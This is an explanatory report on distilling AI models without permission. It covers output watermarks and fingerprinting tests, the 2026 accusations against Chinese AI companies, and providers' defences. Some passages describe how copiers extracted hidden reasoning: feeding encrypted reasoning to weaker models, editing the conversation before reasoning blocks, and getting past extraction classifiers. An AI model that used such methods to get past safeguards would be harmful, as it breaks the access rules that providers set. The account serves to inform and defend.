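A provider that can't stop a copier may still want to prove afterwards that the copying happened. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* that marking a model's outputs lets its owner attribute a copy and go to court, but doesn't prevent distillation. By the time a test succeeds, the copier already has the student model. The proof could also justify banning a customer or help persuade a government to impose sanctions. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) write in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* that companies that accuse others of distillation lack statistically grounded methods to back up the claim.

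A test needs a signal that the teacher's students have and other models don't. The most reliable signals are fingerprints, which are statistical patterns that the provider puts into the teacher's outputs so it can later look for them in a student.

### A watermark in the choice of tokens

Most text fingerprints build on watermarks that were designed to identify machine-written text. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes one such watermark. Before the model writes each token, software feeds the previous token and a secret key into a function that returns a random-looking number, which is always the same for the same input. The software uses that number to select a fixed share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary as the "green list", then adds a constant $\delta$ to the logits of the green tokens.

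Suppose the model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, only B is green, and $\delta$ is 2. The watermark changes these to 0.21, 0.76 and 0.03. If A had started at 0.99 and B at 0.01, A would only fall to 0.93. The watermark therefore rarely stops "Obama" from following "Barack", but it is weak in text where the next token is usually predictable, such as simple code.

Anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens in a passage. In one test, half the vocabulary was green and passages were 200 tokens long. A threshold of 128 green tokens detected 98.4% of the watermarked passages, with an expected false alarm rate of 3 in 100,000.

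### How a student picks up the watermark

A student that trains on watermarked text learns the teacher's skewed token choices. If the teacher produced a particular token unusually often after a certain pair of tokens, the student will also give that token a higher probability after that pair. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues call this effect radioactivity in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024).

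The green list for one pair of tokens gives no information about the list for another, so the student doesn't learn the rule behind the lists, only the bias for pairs that occurred in its training text. Those pairs make up a small part of its ordinary output, and the usual watermark detector proved ineffective on that output. Sander and colleagues strengthened the signal by scoring hundreds of thousands of tokens and concentrating on pairs common in the teacher's watermarked text. When the student's weights are public, a tester can also run the teacher's text through the student and examine its prediction at every position.

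In their main experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model wrote 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens. They then trained the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on mixtures of watermarked and ordinary text from the Llama 2 model. The table shows how small a watermarked share they could detect, along with the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a signal at least as strong.

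| What the provider has | Student's weights are public | Student can only be queried |
|---|---|---|
| A record of the text it sold to the copier | 1% (p < 10⁻³⁰) | 1% (p < 10⁻¹⁰) |
| No such record | 5% (p < 10⁻⁵) | 10% (p < 10⁻⁵) |

Testing a student through its API took roughly 10,000 queries, which a provider could easily afford. The watermark did not significantly change the student's benchmark scores, so a copier would be unlikely to notice it from those scores.

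### A worked test

Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green at each step. A provider collects 10,000 suitable tokens from a suspected student and finds that 2,650 are green, when it would expect 2,500 from a model with no connection to the watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' formula measures the excess in standard deviations. If $G$ is the number of green tokens among $n$, then

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma n}{\sqrt{n\gamma(1-\gamma)}} = \frac{2650 - 2500}{\sqrt{10000 \times 0.25 \times 0.75}} = \frac{150}{43.3} \approx 3.5$$

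The p-value is about 0.0003. Nobody reading the text would notice an excess of 1.5 percentage points. With the same excess in a sample of only 1,000 tokens, 265 would be green and $z$ would be 1.1, and chance would produce a result at least that high about 14% of the time.

The formula treats every token as a separate piece of evidence, which can greatly overstate the evidence when text repeats. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack" and a text repeats the name 100 times, the repetitions amount to only one piece of evidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore count each repeated phrase only once. Sander and colleagues found that a student prompted with watermarked text may also repeat green phrases from the prompt. Until they excluded these phrases, the test gave an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ for students that had never trained on watermarked text. With the exclusion, the average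 was 0.42, close to the 0.5 that a valid test should give. An extremely small p-value therefore doesn't prove that a test is sound, and a provider should first show that its procedure does not flag models known to be unrelated.

The choice of formula matters too. Xu and colleagues use a more cautious bound that assumes less about how the green share varies:

$$p = e^{-2n(g-\gamma)^2}$$

where $g$ is the observed green share. For the same 2,650 tokens it gives 0.011 instead of 0.0003.

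### What the p-value establishes

A p-value of 0.0003 means that a model unconnected with the secret key would produce a result at least this extreme about 3 times in 10,000. It is not the probability that the suspect is innocent, which also depends on how many of the tested models are copies. Suppose a provider tests 10,000 models, 10 of which trained on its text, and the test detects all 10. At this threshold, it will also flag about 3 of the other 9,990, so about 3 of the 13 accusations will be false. The same result would be much more convincing if the provider had tested only one model and already had good reason to suspect it.

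The provider must also choose the key before it sees the suspect's output. If it tried 3,000 keys afterwards, it could expect about one to give a p-value this low by chance.

Even when the test rules out chance, it shows only that the student was trained on watermarked text or text derived from it, not who obtained the text.

### Fingerprints designed for students

An ordinary watermark raises the logits of all green tokens equally, including tokens from which a student will learn little. Xu and colleagues adapted antidistillation sampling to choose better ones. Their method also uses a proxy student, but to make the watermark easier to learn rather than to spoil the text. It changes the teacher's logit for each token $i$ in proportion to

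$$\Delta_i = s_i(g_i - L)$$

where $s_i$ is the proxy's probability for the token, $g_i$ is 1 for a green token and 0 for any other, and $L$ is the total probability that the proxy gives to green tokens. Suppose the proxy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and B and C are green. Then $L$ is 0.4, and $\Delta$ is −0.24 for A, 0.18 for B and 0.06 for C. An ordinary watermark would raise B and C equally, but this method raises B three times as much. Training a student on C mostly raises the probability of a token it will still rarely write, so it adds little to the green total.

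The derivation assumes that training on one token doesn't affect the logits of the others. This assumption holds exactly only if training updates just the student's last layer, so for real students the formula is an approximation.

Xu and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K. They trained 100 students on text from each method and another 100 on unmarked text. In the most realistic setting, the student came from a different model family than the proxy, and the tester could only query the student and had no record of its training data. At a threshold that flagged none of the 100 unmarked students, the new method detected 55% of the marked students and the ordinary watermark detected 24%. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

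The teacher's accuracy was 67% with the new fingerprint and 66% with the ordinary watermark, so the fingerprint detected more students without lowering accuracy any further. But both figures are low for this teacher, which Allouah and colleagues measured at 87.2% without any alteration. They may have tested it differently, but fingerprinting at this strength seems to have lowered accuracy by around 20 percentage points and still missed almost half the students. Weaker settings left the teacher at about 80%, with a fainter signal. The small amount of training text, 7,473 problems, may partly explain why the signal was so much weaker than in Sander and colleagues' experiment, where the students trained on 14 million tokens.

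### Ownership tests for encoders

Embeddings contain no tokens to count, so researchers have designed other tests for encoders. Peng, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Copying My Model?*, proposed EmbMarker for services that sell text embeddings. The provider secretly chooses 20 fairly common trigger words and a target vector $t$. For a text with embedding $e$ that contains $k$ different trigger words, the service returns

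$$(1-Q)\,e + Q\,t, \qquad Q = \frac{\min(k,4)}{4}$$

scaled to a length of one. Most texts contain no trigger words, and most of the others contain only one, so their embeddings move partway towards the target. A student trained on these embeddings learns the same shift. To test a suspect, the provider sends it some texts made up of four trigger words and others with none, and checks whether the first group's embeddings are closer to the target.

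Peng and colleagues applied this watermark to embeddings from OpenAI and trained copies on four datasets. All four copies showed the signal, with p-values below 10⁻⁵, and the watermark changed the accuracy of a customer's classifier by at most about 0.2 percentage points. For copies of the unmarked service, some p-values may have been as low as 0.03. The common threshold of 0.05 could therefore have produced a false accusation, and the researchers recommend 0.005. *WARDEN* (2024) demonstrates a way for a copier to remove the watermark and proposes a defence that uses several secret watermarks, each of which can give the provider evidence of copying.

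*StegGuard* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) leaves the service's outputs unchanged. It trains two small networks around the provider's image encoder. One hides a random 64-bit string in a picture, and the other reads the string back from the encoder's embedding of that picture. The second network can also read most of the bits from a copy's embeddings, because a copy processes pictures similarly. With an unrelated encoder, it gets about half the bits wrong, as expected by chance. In tests on 20 copies and 20 independent encoders, the copies had p-values between 10⁻¹⁴ and 10⁻⁸, and the independent encoders had p-values of about 0.9. The method still worked with 100 pictures, and after the copier had fine-tuned the copy or added moderate noise to its embeddings.

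Dataset inference uses the provider's private training data as the signature. An encoder treats pictures it trained on slightly differently from new ones, and a copy inherits some of this difference. In *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models* (2022), Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues split the private data in two and fit a statistical model to the suspect's embeddings of one half. If the statistical model fits the embeddings of the other half better than those of new pictures of the same kind, they conclude that the suspect derives from the private data.

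The test worked for copies trained on many queries, but less reliably for others. For an encoder trained on ImageNet and copied with ImageNet pictures, the test was inconclusive up to 30,000 queries, then gave a p-value of 0.004 at 40,000 and 0.00003 at 250,000. With CIFAR10 pictures, the p-values were erratic, rising from about 10⁻²⁰ at 10,000 queries to 0.09 at 30,000. Dziedzic and colleagues acknowledge that the test can miss a copy or wrongly flag an independent encoder. Their threshold of 0.05 would in principle flag one independent encoder in 20.

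The test also can't distinguish a copier from a developer who trained directly on the same data, so the data must be private. StegGuard could have a related problem. If two companies distil encoders from the same public teacher, as developers often do, their encoders may resemble each other even though neither copied the other.

### A model that gives another company's name

People often suspect distillation when a model is asked what it is and names another company's product. Distillation can cause this, because the teacher's answers sometimes include its name and a student trained on them learns to write it.

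But a developer who never queried the teacher could get the same result. The web has many chatbot transcripts that include the chatbot's name, and a model that trains on web text learns which name usually follows "I am an AI model called". People also share collections of chatbot answers, like the conversations Gudibande and colleagues trained on. Sander and colleagues mention that a developer may also pay crowd workers for original text, which the workers then write with ChatGPT.

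A model's use of the teacher's name may be only weak evidence of distillation. Suppose 60% of models distilled from a certain teacher would sometimes give its name, as would 30% of models whose developers used only web data. These figures are invented, and the main difficulty is that nobody knows the true ones. With these figures, seeing the name doubles the odds that the developer distilled the teacher. If the odds were one to nine before, they are now two to nine, a probability of 18%. By comparison, Xu and colleagues' fingerprint flagged 55% of marked students and probably no more than 3% of other models, so a positive result would multiply the odds by about 18 or more. The absence of the name is also weak evidence, since a copier can search the training text for it and delete it.

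Similar phrasing is also weak evidence that one model was trained on another. The models that Gudibande and colleagues trained on ChatGPT's outputs picked up its lists and authoritative tone, but a model could also acquire that style from public text, or because its developer's human raters prefer tidy lists.

Shared mistakes can be better evidence if they are peculiar enough. Suppose two models both get the same 100 four-option questions wrong. If they chose among the wrong options at random, they would give the same wrong answer about 33 times. Agreement on 60 would be suspicious, but it could also arise because models are more likely to choose some wrong options than others, or because both may have been trained on the same mistaken web pages. Their agreement should therefore be compared with that of pairs of models known to be independent, which are hard to find because most developers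 train on much of the same web. An invented citation that appears in both models' answers would be stronger evidence than a common misconception, unless someone had already posted the citation online.

A watermark avoids the problem of the unknown baseline because the provider picks the green lists at random, so no model should favour them by accident. A model could still pick up the watermark second-hand, from watermarked answers posted on the web. The strength of the signal helps a little to rule this out. Without a record of the text, Sander and colleagues needed 5% to 10% of the fine-tuning data to carry the watermark, and a few stray web pages would probably fall well short of that. A developer who downloaded a large public collection of the teacher's answers might reach that share.

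### Diluted and missing signals

A copier's training set usually contains text from many sources, which weakens any one fingerprint. A provider may also weaken its own fingerprint by marking only the answers it sends to suspicious accounts. When Xu and colleagues mixed marked and unmarked answers, their method and the ordinary watermark both weakened as the marked share fell. Their method remained stronger until the share was so small that neither worked well.

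Later training can also weaken the evidence. When Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a student again on text written by people, the typical p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still strong evidence. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) reports that students trained to write watermarked text could lose that ability after fine-tuning on ordinary text. The strength of the evidence also depends on the language the provider tests. A student trained on watermarked English gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁰ in English, but about 10⁻² in the tested language where the evidence was weakest.

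A copier may also remove the signal deliberately. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, found that copiers could completely remove an inherited watermark, in one case while keeping the skill the student had gained. A negative test therefore doesn't rule out copying. The tests are most likely to catch copiers who took no precautions and developers who used the teacher's text without knowing it.

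### Who would verify a claim

A provider that accuses a competitor has an interest in the result, and it is usually the only one with the secret key. Kirchenbauer and colleagues note that the owner of a watermark can publish the detector or keep it private. Publishing it would let outsiders repeat the test but would also make the watermark easier to remove or forge. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* warns that someone could imitate a provider's watermark in harmful text to damage its reputation. Someone could also incriminate another developer by putting text with a forged watermark where that developer was likely to collect it.

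Dziedzic and colleagues assume a third-party arbitrator, such as law enforcement, with access to the private training data and all the encoders in dispute. A text watermark would need a similar arrangement. The provider could deposit its key with the arbitrator before accusing anyone, so that it couldn't later pick a key that favours its case. The arbitrator could then run the same test on the suspect model and on models known to be unrelated.

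The arbitrator would also need the suspect's cooperation or the power to compel it. A tester with only API access can't rule out that the suspect swapped or altered the model before the test. Access to the weights would make the test more sensitive, and the suspect's training records could show whether the text came from the teacher's API, a contractor or a public download. The provider's account records might help link the text to a particular customer.

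## What providers and governments have reported from deployed services

A company that sells access to a model can see who pays for each account, where the requests come from and what they contain. In 2026 several US providers used these records to accuse named competitors of copying, and US government agencies made similar accusations.

### The accusations of February 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that copiers had targeted their models. OpenAI made its claim in a memo. Google reported an attack of 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which alleges that three Chinese AI companies generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude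 in China, so it accuses the companies of breaching its regional restrictions as well as its terms of service.

| Company | Exchanges | Share of total | What the requests sought | Stated basis for naming the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | under 1% | Reasoning, grading, rewritten answers on political topics | Metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | about 20% | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
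| MiniMax | over 13 million | almost 80% | Coding by AI agents, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, timing against the company's public roadmap |

The accounts averaged nearly 700 exchanges each. A programmer who uses Claude all day could reach that in a few weeks, so many of these accounts may have looked ordinary on their own.

Some requests attributed to DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, so the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Others gave Claude a finished response and asked it to imagine the reasoning behind that response and write it out step by step. Anthropic says this produced large amounts of reasoning data for training. As with the RECAST method, the result would be a plausible rationale, not the model's original reasoning trace.

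The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a student model gained. Muennighoff and colleagues greatly improved a model's mathematics with 1,000 selected traces, while Gudibande and colleagues found that more ChatGPT conversations sometimes made a student worse. The count also depends on the type of work, since an AI agent repairing a program may need dozens of exchanges for one task. At 50 per task (an invented figure), MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would amount to 260,000 examples.

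DeepSeek's smaller number is also hard to interpret. When the company used its own model to grade pairs for R1, it made at least 264,000 comparisons (four for each of 66,000 pairs). If each comparison took one exchange, 150,000 exchanges with Claude would have covered fewer than 38,000 pairs, even if DeepSeek had used them all for grading. That could still be a useful dataset, but it's much smaller than "industrial scale" suggests.

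### What account records can show

If hundreds of accounts share a few payment cards and send requests at coordinated times, one operator probably runs them all. But that operator may be a reseller. Anthropic describes commercial proxy services that resell access to Claude, including one that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. In such a case, the provider could use a shared card to identify the reseller but would need other evidence to identify the customer doing the distillation.

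Network addresses can point to a company unless a proxy hides them. Request metadata, the technical details that accompany a prompt, can be more specific. Anthropic says it traced accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and that industry partners saw some of the same actors on their own platforms. This is probably its best evidence of who was responsible, but its post doesn't reproduce the metadata, so outsiders can't check the identification.

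Even knowing for certain that an AI company is behind an account doesn't show why it is using Claude, because engineers at AI companies also use Claude to write ordinary software. The prompts are better evidence of purpose. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning. Any business might send that prompt once, but Anthropic saw variations of it tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. A company testing a product might also send repetitive prompts, but it would have little reason to spread them over so many accounts.

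When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This timing also suggests that MiniMax was copying from the best model available, though any customer who upgrades promptly would do the same. Anthropic says it could follow this campaign from data generation to the launch of MiniMax's model, which ties the requests to a product more closely than in the other two cases.

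None of these records shows that a student trained on the answers. A fingerprint in the student's own output could show this, but Anthropic's post doesn't report such a test. The post uses "behavioral fingerprinting" to mean recognising patterns in the requests that reach Anthropic's servers.

### Attempts to extract hidden reasoning

In June, Anthropic also accused the Chinese company Alibaba of distilling its models. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic called this the largest known distillation attack on its models and said it ran from 22 April to 5 June.

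OpenAI then described a July campaign aimed at the hidden reasoning of its models. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, the campaign began at low volume on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, when more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that followed an extraction pattern. The Tribune adds that OpenAI found related prompts from more than 15,000 users and had stopped the campaign by 28 July. The operators used the service itself to turn encrypted reasoning back into readable text, without breaking OpenAI's encryption.

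OpenAI attributed only a core cluster of this activity to individuals associated with Moonshot, rather than the whole campaign to the company. It said it didn't know whether all the operators worked together. It also gave no success rate, so we can't tell how many traces the campaign produced. If only one request in ten had worked, the two busiest days would have produced 1,600 traces, more than Muennighoff and colleagues used.

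Moonshot released its latest model, Kimi K3, on 16 July, eight days before the requests peaked. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* raises the possibility that Moonshot used OpenAI's models to help train K3, but only the low-volume requests from the first half of July could have contributed, and only if Moonshot used them very late in training. The larger batch would have been useful for a later model.

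In September Anthropic further alleged that Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, using 5,380 fraudulent accounts, Tom's Hardware reports. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* mentions one such request, linked to China's People's Liberation Army, for an analysis of surveillance footage. These customers would have been reading Claude's answers while thinking they were using Kimi. Moonshot could keep the answers as training data, but it would also have an immediate commercial reason to relay the requests, since it could sell better answers than its own model would give. Anthropic says that Moonshot also saved encrypted reasoning and later got Claude to turn it back into full traces, which is better evidence that it wanted training data.

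Asianet Newsable reports that by November OpenAI was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week, and that OpenAI said the pace had increased significantly over the summer. OKDiario reports that OpenAI attributed some of the copying attempts to DeepSeek and to people linked to Moonshot. A rising number of closed accounts could reflect more copying, better detection, or copiers spreading the same requests over more accounts.

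### The joint advisory and its dates

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes it as the US government's most detailed public account of the subject. The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI took billions of tokens from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy rather than a supplement to it.

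The advisory lists the teachers and the skills that each company allegedly copied. It says that DeepSeek used 12 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But most of those teachers didn't exist yet when DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek later released updated versions, so the next table shows when each teacher became available.

| DeepSeek version | Release | Listed teachers that first came out between the previous version and this one |
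|---|---|---|
| V3, original | December 2024 | GPT-4, GPT-4o (both already available) |
| R1, original | January 2025 | none |
| V3, first update | March 2025 | Claude 3.7 |
| R1, update | May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The advisory also lists "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which aren't names OpenAI has used. They probably refer to small versions of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

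Later versions could explain much of the list. GPT-5 came out about two weeks before V3.1, so it could have contributed at most to the last stage of that model's training, but it could have played a larger part in V3.2's. However, the advisory's passage on DeepSeek doesn't mention later versions and describes R1 as released in early 2025. Later versions also don't explain the stated period. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, so DeepSeek can't have queried the public versions by "mid-2025" in the usual sense. The agencies may have used "R1 and V3" loosely for two families of models and put the end of the campaign too early.

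These errors weaken the advisory as evidence about the original R1, though they don't show that DeepSeek copied nothing. Of the teachers whose release dates are clear, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available in time, and neither writes the long reasoning traces R1 is known for. DeepSeek says R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. GPT-4o could have made a smaller contribution by supplying ordinary examples of good replies.

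The claims about Moonshot fit the release dates better. The advisory alleges that Moonshot used GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 for K3. Anthropic published the documentation for Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, about five weeks before K3, so this data could have affected K3's final training but not its long pre-training. The same list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI publishes. A developer can train on its output without an OpenAI account, so the list seems to mix suspicious use with ordinary use.

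According to the passage on MiniMax, the company also used Claude Code for its own software development. That use may have broken Anthropic's access rules, but it isn't distillation, which is a reason not to treat every exchange from a MiniMax account as training data.

### Replies from China

The Chinese embassy dismissed the US government's accusations in April as "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026), a Reuters report from July, says China accused Washington of "hegemonism" in AI and argued that US companies had done similar things. It also reports that Moonshot denied building K3 by distillation and credited its own innovations. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Z.AI, which Anthropic accused in October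 of trying to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3, didn't immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

US and Chinese officials also discussed the matter privately in Chengdu in July. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard development technique, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a November Reuters report in The Straits Times. A US official said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

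The Chinese officials are right that the technique is standard, but this doesn't address the allegation that companies used false accounts to collect a competitor's output. Reuters reports that some Chinese developers have asked China's industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection of training data begins, so they evidently see a distinction too.

### Chinese documents that describe the training

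Reuters found evidence in documents written by the people who trained the student models. It reviewed more than 80 academic papers and patents, including research from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, for its July report, and more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents for its November report.

Researchers have explained in several papers what they did with the output. In November 2024, a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and made 10,750 bilingual examples for training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the responses before training smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai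 Jiao Tong University and Meituan, a food-delivery company, used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of programming agents and trained a smaller model to do the same.

The military examples are even narrower. Researchers in a military intelligence unit had GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could run entirely inside military networks. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to generate data for a model that classifies social media posts. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, who analysed more than 60 of the papers, says that military scientists are systematically capturing the reasoning steps of Western models.

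These papers show that training took place, which account records can't show. They also show how little data some projects used. But they describe work that the researchers were willing to publish, often with teacher models well behind the best available. The Alibaba paper is the most relevant to the accusations because it concerns the Qwen family, but a published method for adding training material in other languages doesn't show that the company's best models depend on copying Claude or GPT-5.

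Chinese government documents encourage distillation but don't tell companies to distil American models, according to Reuters. In January 2026, for example, eight agencies issued a policy package on AI in manufacturing that supports training, fine-tuning and distillation. A factory that distils an open Chinese model into a smaller one would be following that policy, so the documents are weak evidence that the government knew about campaigns against US companies.

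### How much copying contributed

People disagree about how much distillation explains the progress of Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters says that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

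A 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calls unauthorised distillation a strategic vulnerability that helps China's AI companies follow the leaders more quickly. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, adds that the benefit can compound, because a company that copies a good model has a better starting point for its next one. Bahrad Sokhansanj, in a commentary on proposed restrictions, thinks policymakers should first ask how much distillation contributes to the threat.

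The training experiments support a position between these. Copied reasoning seems mostly to bring out skill the base model already has, and several Chinese companies pre-train strong base models. Their engineering and the copied data may each make the other more valuable, in which case there is no simple way to divide the credit between them. A company could measure its gain from distillation by training the same base model with and without the US models' output, but the only companies able to run that comparison have little reason to publish it.

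The accusers also have an interest in how much distillation is thought to have contributed to China's progress. Anthropic supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. It argues that this progress makes the restrictions look ineffective only because outsiders can't see how much of it came from US models. This may be correct, but a high estimate helps both Anthropic's policy argument and its business.

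### Limits on accounts

Providers have responded with several measures, each of which makes a different step of copying harder, starting with getting access. Anthropic has strengthened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which copiers had exploited most, and OpenAI has tightened its sign-up controls. Identity checks raise the price of an account, but copiers can still buy access from resellers, who Anthropic says replace banned accounts with new ones.

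Limits on each account's usage don't help much against a copier with thousands of accounts. During the peak of the July campaign, OpenAI received an average of about four extraction requests per user over two days, too few for any reasonable daily quota to stop. OpenAI had to detect the campaign by noticing that thousands of accounts were sending the same kind of prompt.

The NSA, CISA and FBI also suggest comparing an account's usage with the price of its subscription, because companies allegedly buy premium subscriptions and share them among teams of developers. Another signal is a new account that immediately uses its maximum allowance. An enthusiastic new customer could do the same, so neither signal is enough without others, such as shared payment details.

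Copiers also spread their requests across providers, cloud platforms and services that combine many companies' models. The agencies therefore recommend that these businesses share information about suspicious activity. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they do, and OpenAI reported its findings on the July campaign to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Sharing could reveal a campaign that looks small to each provider, but if one company wrongly suspects an honest customer, others might then suspect that customer too.

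The advisory also recommends that providers subtly alter the answers they send to suspected copiers. It says that Chinese companies use quality checks to detect such countermeasures. In tests, altered answers have protected models least well against copiers who adapt in this way.

### Limits on requests and on reasoning data

Once a customer has an account, the provider can try to block requests that would expose hidden reasoning. Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier for this. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that internal and external teams tested it and that Anthropic then fixed the bypasses they found. OpenAI also holds back streamed output that might reveal reasoning.

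Other measures protect the encrypted copy of the reasoning that customers receive. In early July, researchers found that they could give encrypted reasoning from an advanced model to a weaker model from the same company, which then wrote it out. They tested this on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Tom's Hardware reports that the method stopped working after the researchers told the companies. OpenAI has since strengthened the barriers between users, organisations and families of models, but still had to extend these protections to versions of its models that partner companies host.

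Anthropic restricts how customers can edit a conversation, because changing the text before a block of encrypted reasoning could lead Claude to print the reasoning. The API now checks that the instructions, tools and earlier messages are unchanged when each block is sent back. If anything differs, it returns an error, unless the developer has chosen to let the service discard the block. The check applies to everyone using Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, but on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 it applies only to API accounts created since 31 August 2026.

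Anthropic started with new accounts because most of the distillation abuse it sees comes from them. Established customers are exempt, which makes an old account more valuable to a copier. On several of the newest models, a block of reasoning can be used only by the account that created it or a linked account. A copier who saves encrypted reasoning before a ban therefore can't unlock it from a new account.

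These rules affect honest developers because they edit conversations too. When a programming agent works for hours, its developer may replace the earlier messages with a summary to save space, which is called compaction. Developers also insert reminders or change the available tools partway through a task. Anthropic offers versions of compaction and tool changes that work with the new checks, but developers have to adapt their software to use them. Discarding the reasoning avoids the error, but Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase the number of output tokens, which customers pay for.

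### Quotas and charges for blocked requests

Anthropic also caps the usage of persistent abusers. Since 24 September it has charged for some requests that its classifiers block before Claude answers, which makes repeated attempts more expensive. KultureGeek reports that the charge applies where Anthropic puts a classifier's error rate below 0.1%.

Charging for blocked requests could make copying more expensive. Suppose each attempt to extract a trace costs five cents, whether or not it works. The roughly 1,850 attempts needed to collect 1,000 traces under OpenAI's original safeguards would cost about $93, and the 500,000 needed under its new ones would cost $25,000. If blocked requests were free, a copier could keep trying at little expense, but would risk losing accounts.

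An innocent customer can face the same charge. As with tests of origin, even a false-positive rate of 0.1% can produce mostly false alarms if real cases are rare. Suppose a provider receives a million requests, 100 of which are extraction attempts, and its classifier catches them all. It would also block about 1,000 honest requests, so about ten of every eleven blocked requests would be innocent. If 10,000 of the million were extraction attempts, only about one in eleven would be. Anthropic says the false-positive rate is below 0.1%, so the actual number of honest requests blocked may be much lower.

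### What Anthropic says the measures achieved

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) says that "early evidence" suggests a fall of around 90 to 99% in the data that copiers harvest. The Straits Times quotes Anthropic as saying that the number of reasoning tokens extracted is 10 to 100 times lower than before. That is the measurement behind the 90 to 99% figure, and it doesn't cover ordinary answers, programs or grades, which a student model can also train on.

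The figures are Anthropic's own, and KultureGeek notes that no independent auditor has confirmed them. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so if copiers have moved to a method it doesn't recognise, the measured amount would fall even though the true amount had not. They could also have turned to other providers. The range is also wide, with copiers still getting ten times as much at one end as at the other.

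Even if copiers collect far fewer tokens, their student models might not learn proportionally less. A copier who used to collect a million traces and now collects 10,000 has lost 99% of them, but still has ten times the 1,000 that Muennighoff and colleagues used. DeepSeek's distilled model was trained on far more traces than theirs and performed better, so the loss could matter to a company that wants the strongest possible student.

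Anthropic also says that it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, sometimes within two hours of the start of a campaign, and blocked trillions of tokens, far more than the billions in the agencies' advisory. Much of the blocked traffic may have come from people who only wanted to use Claude through a reseller, since Anthropic says that resellers mix such requests with those meant for training. Blocking paying traffic at least shows that Anthropic is willing to lose revenue over these measures.

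### Conversation logs from other people

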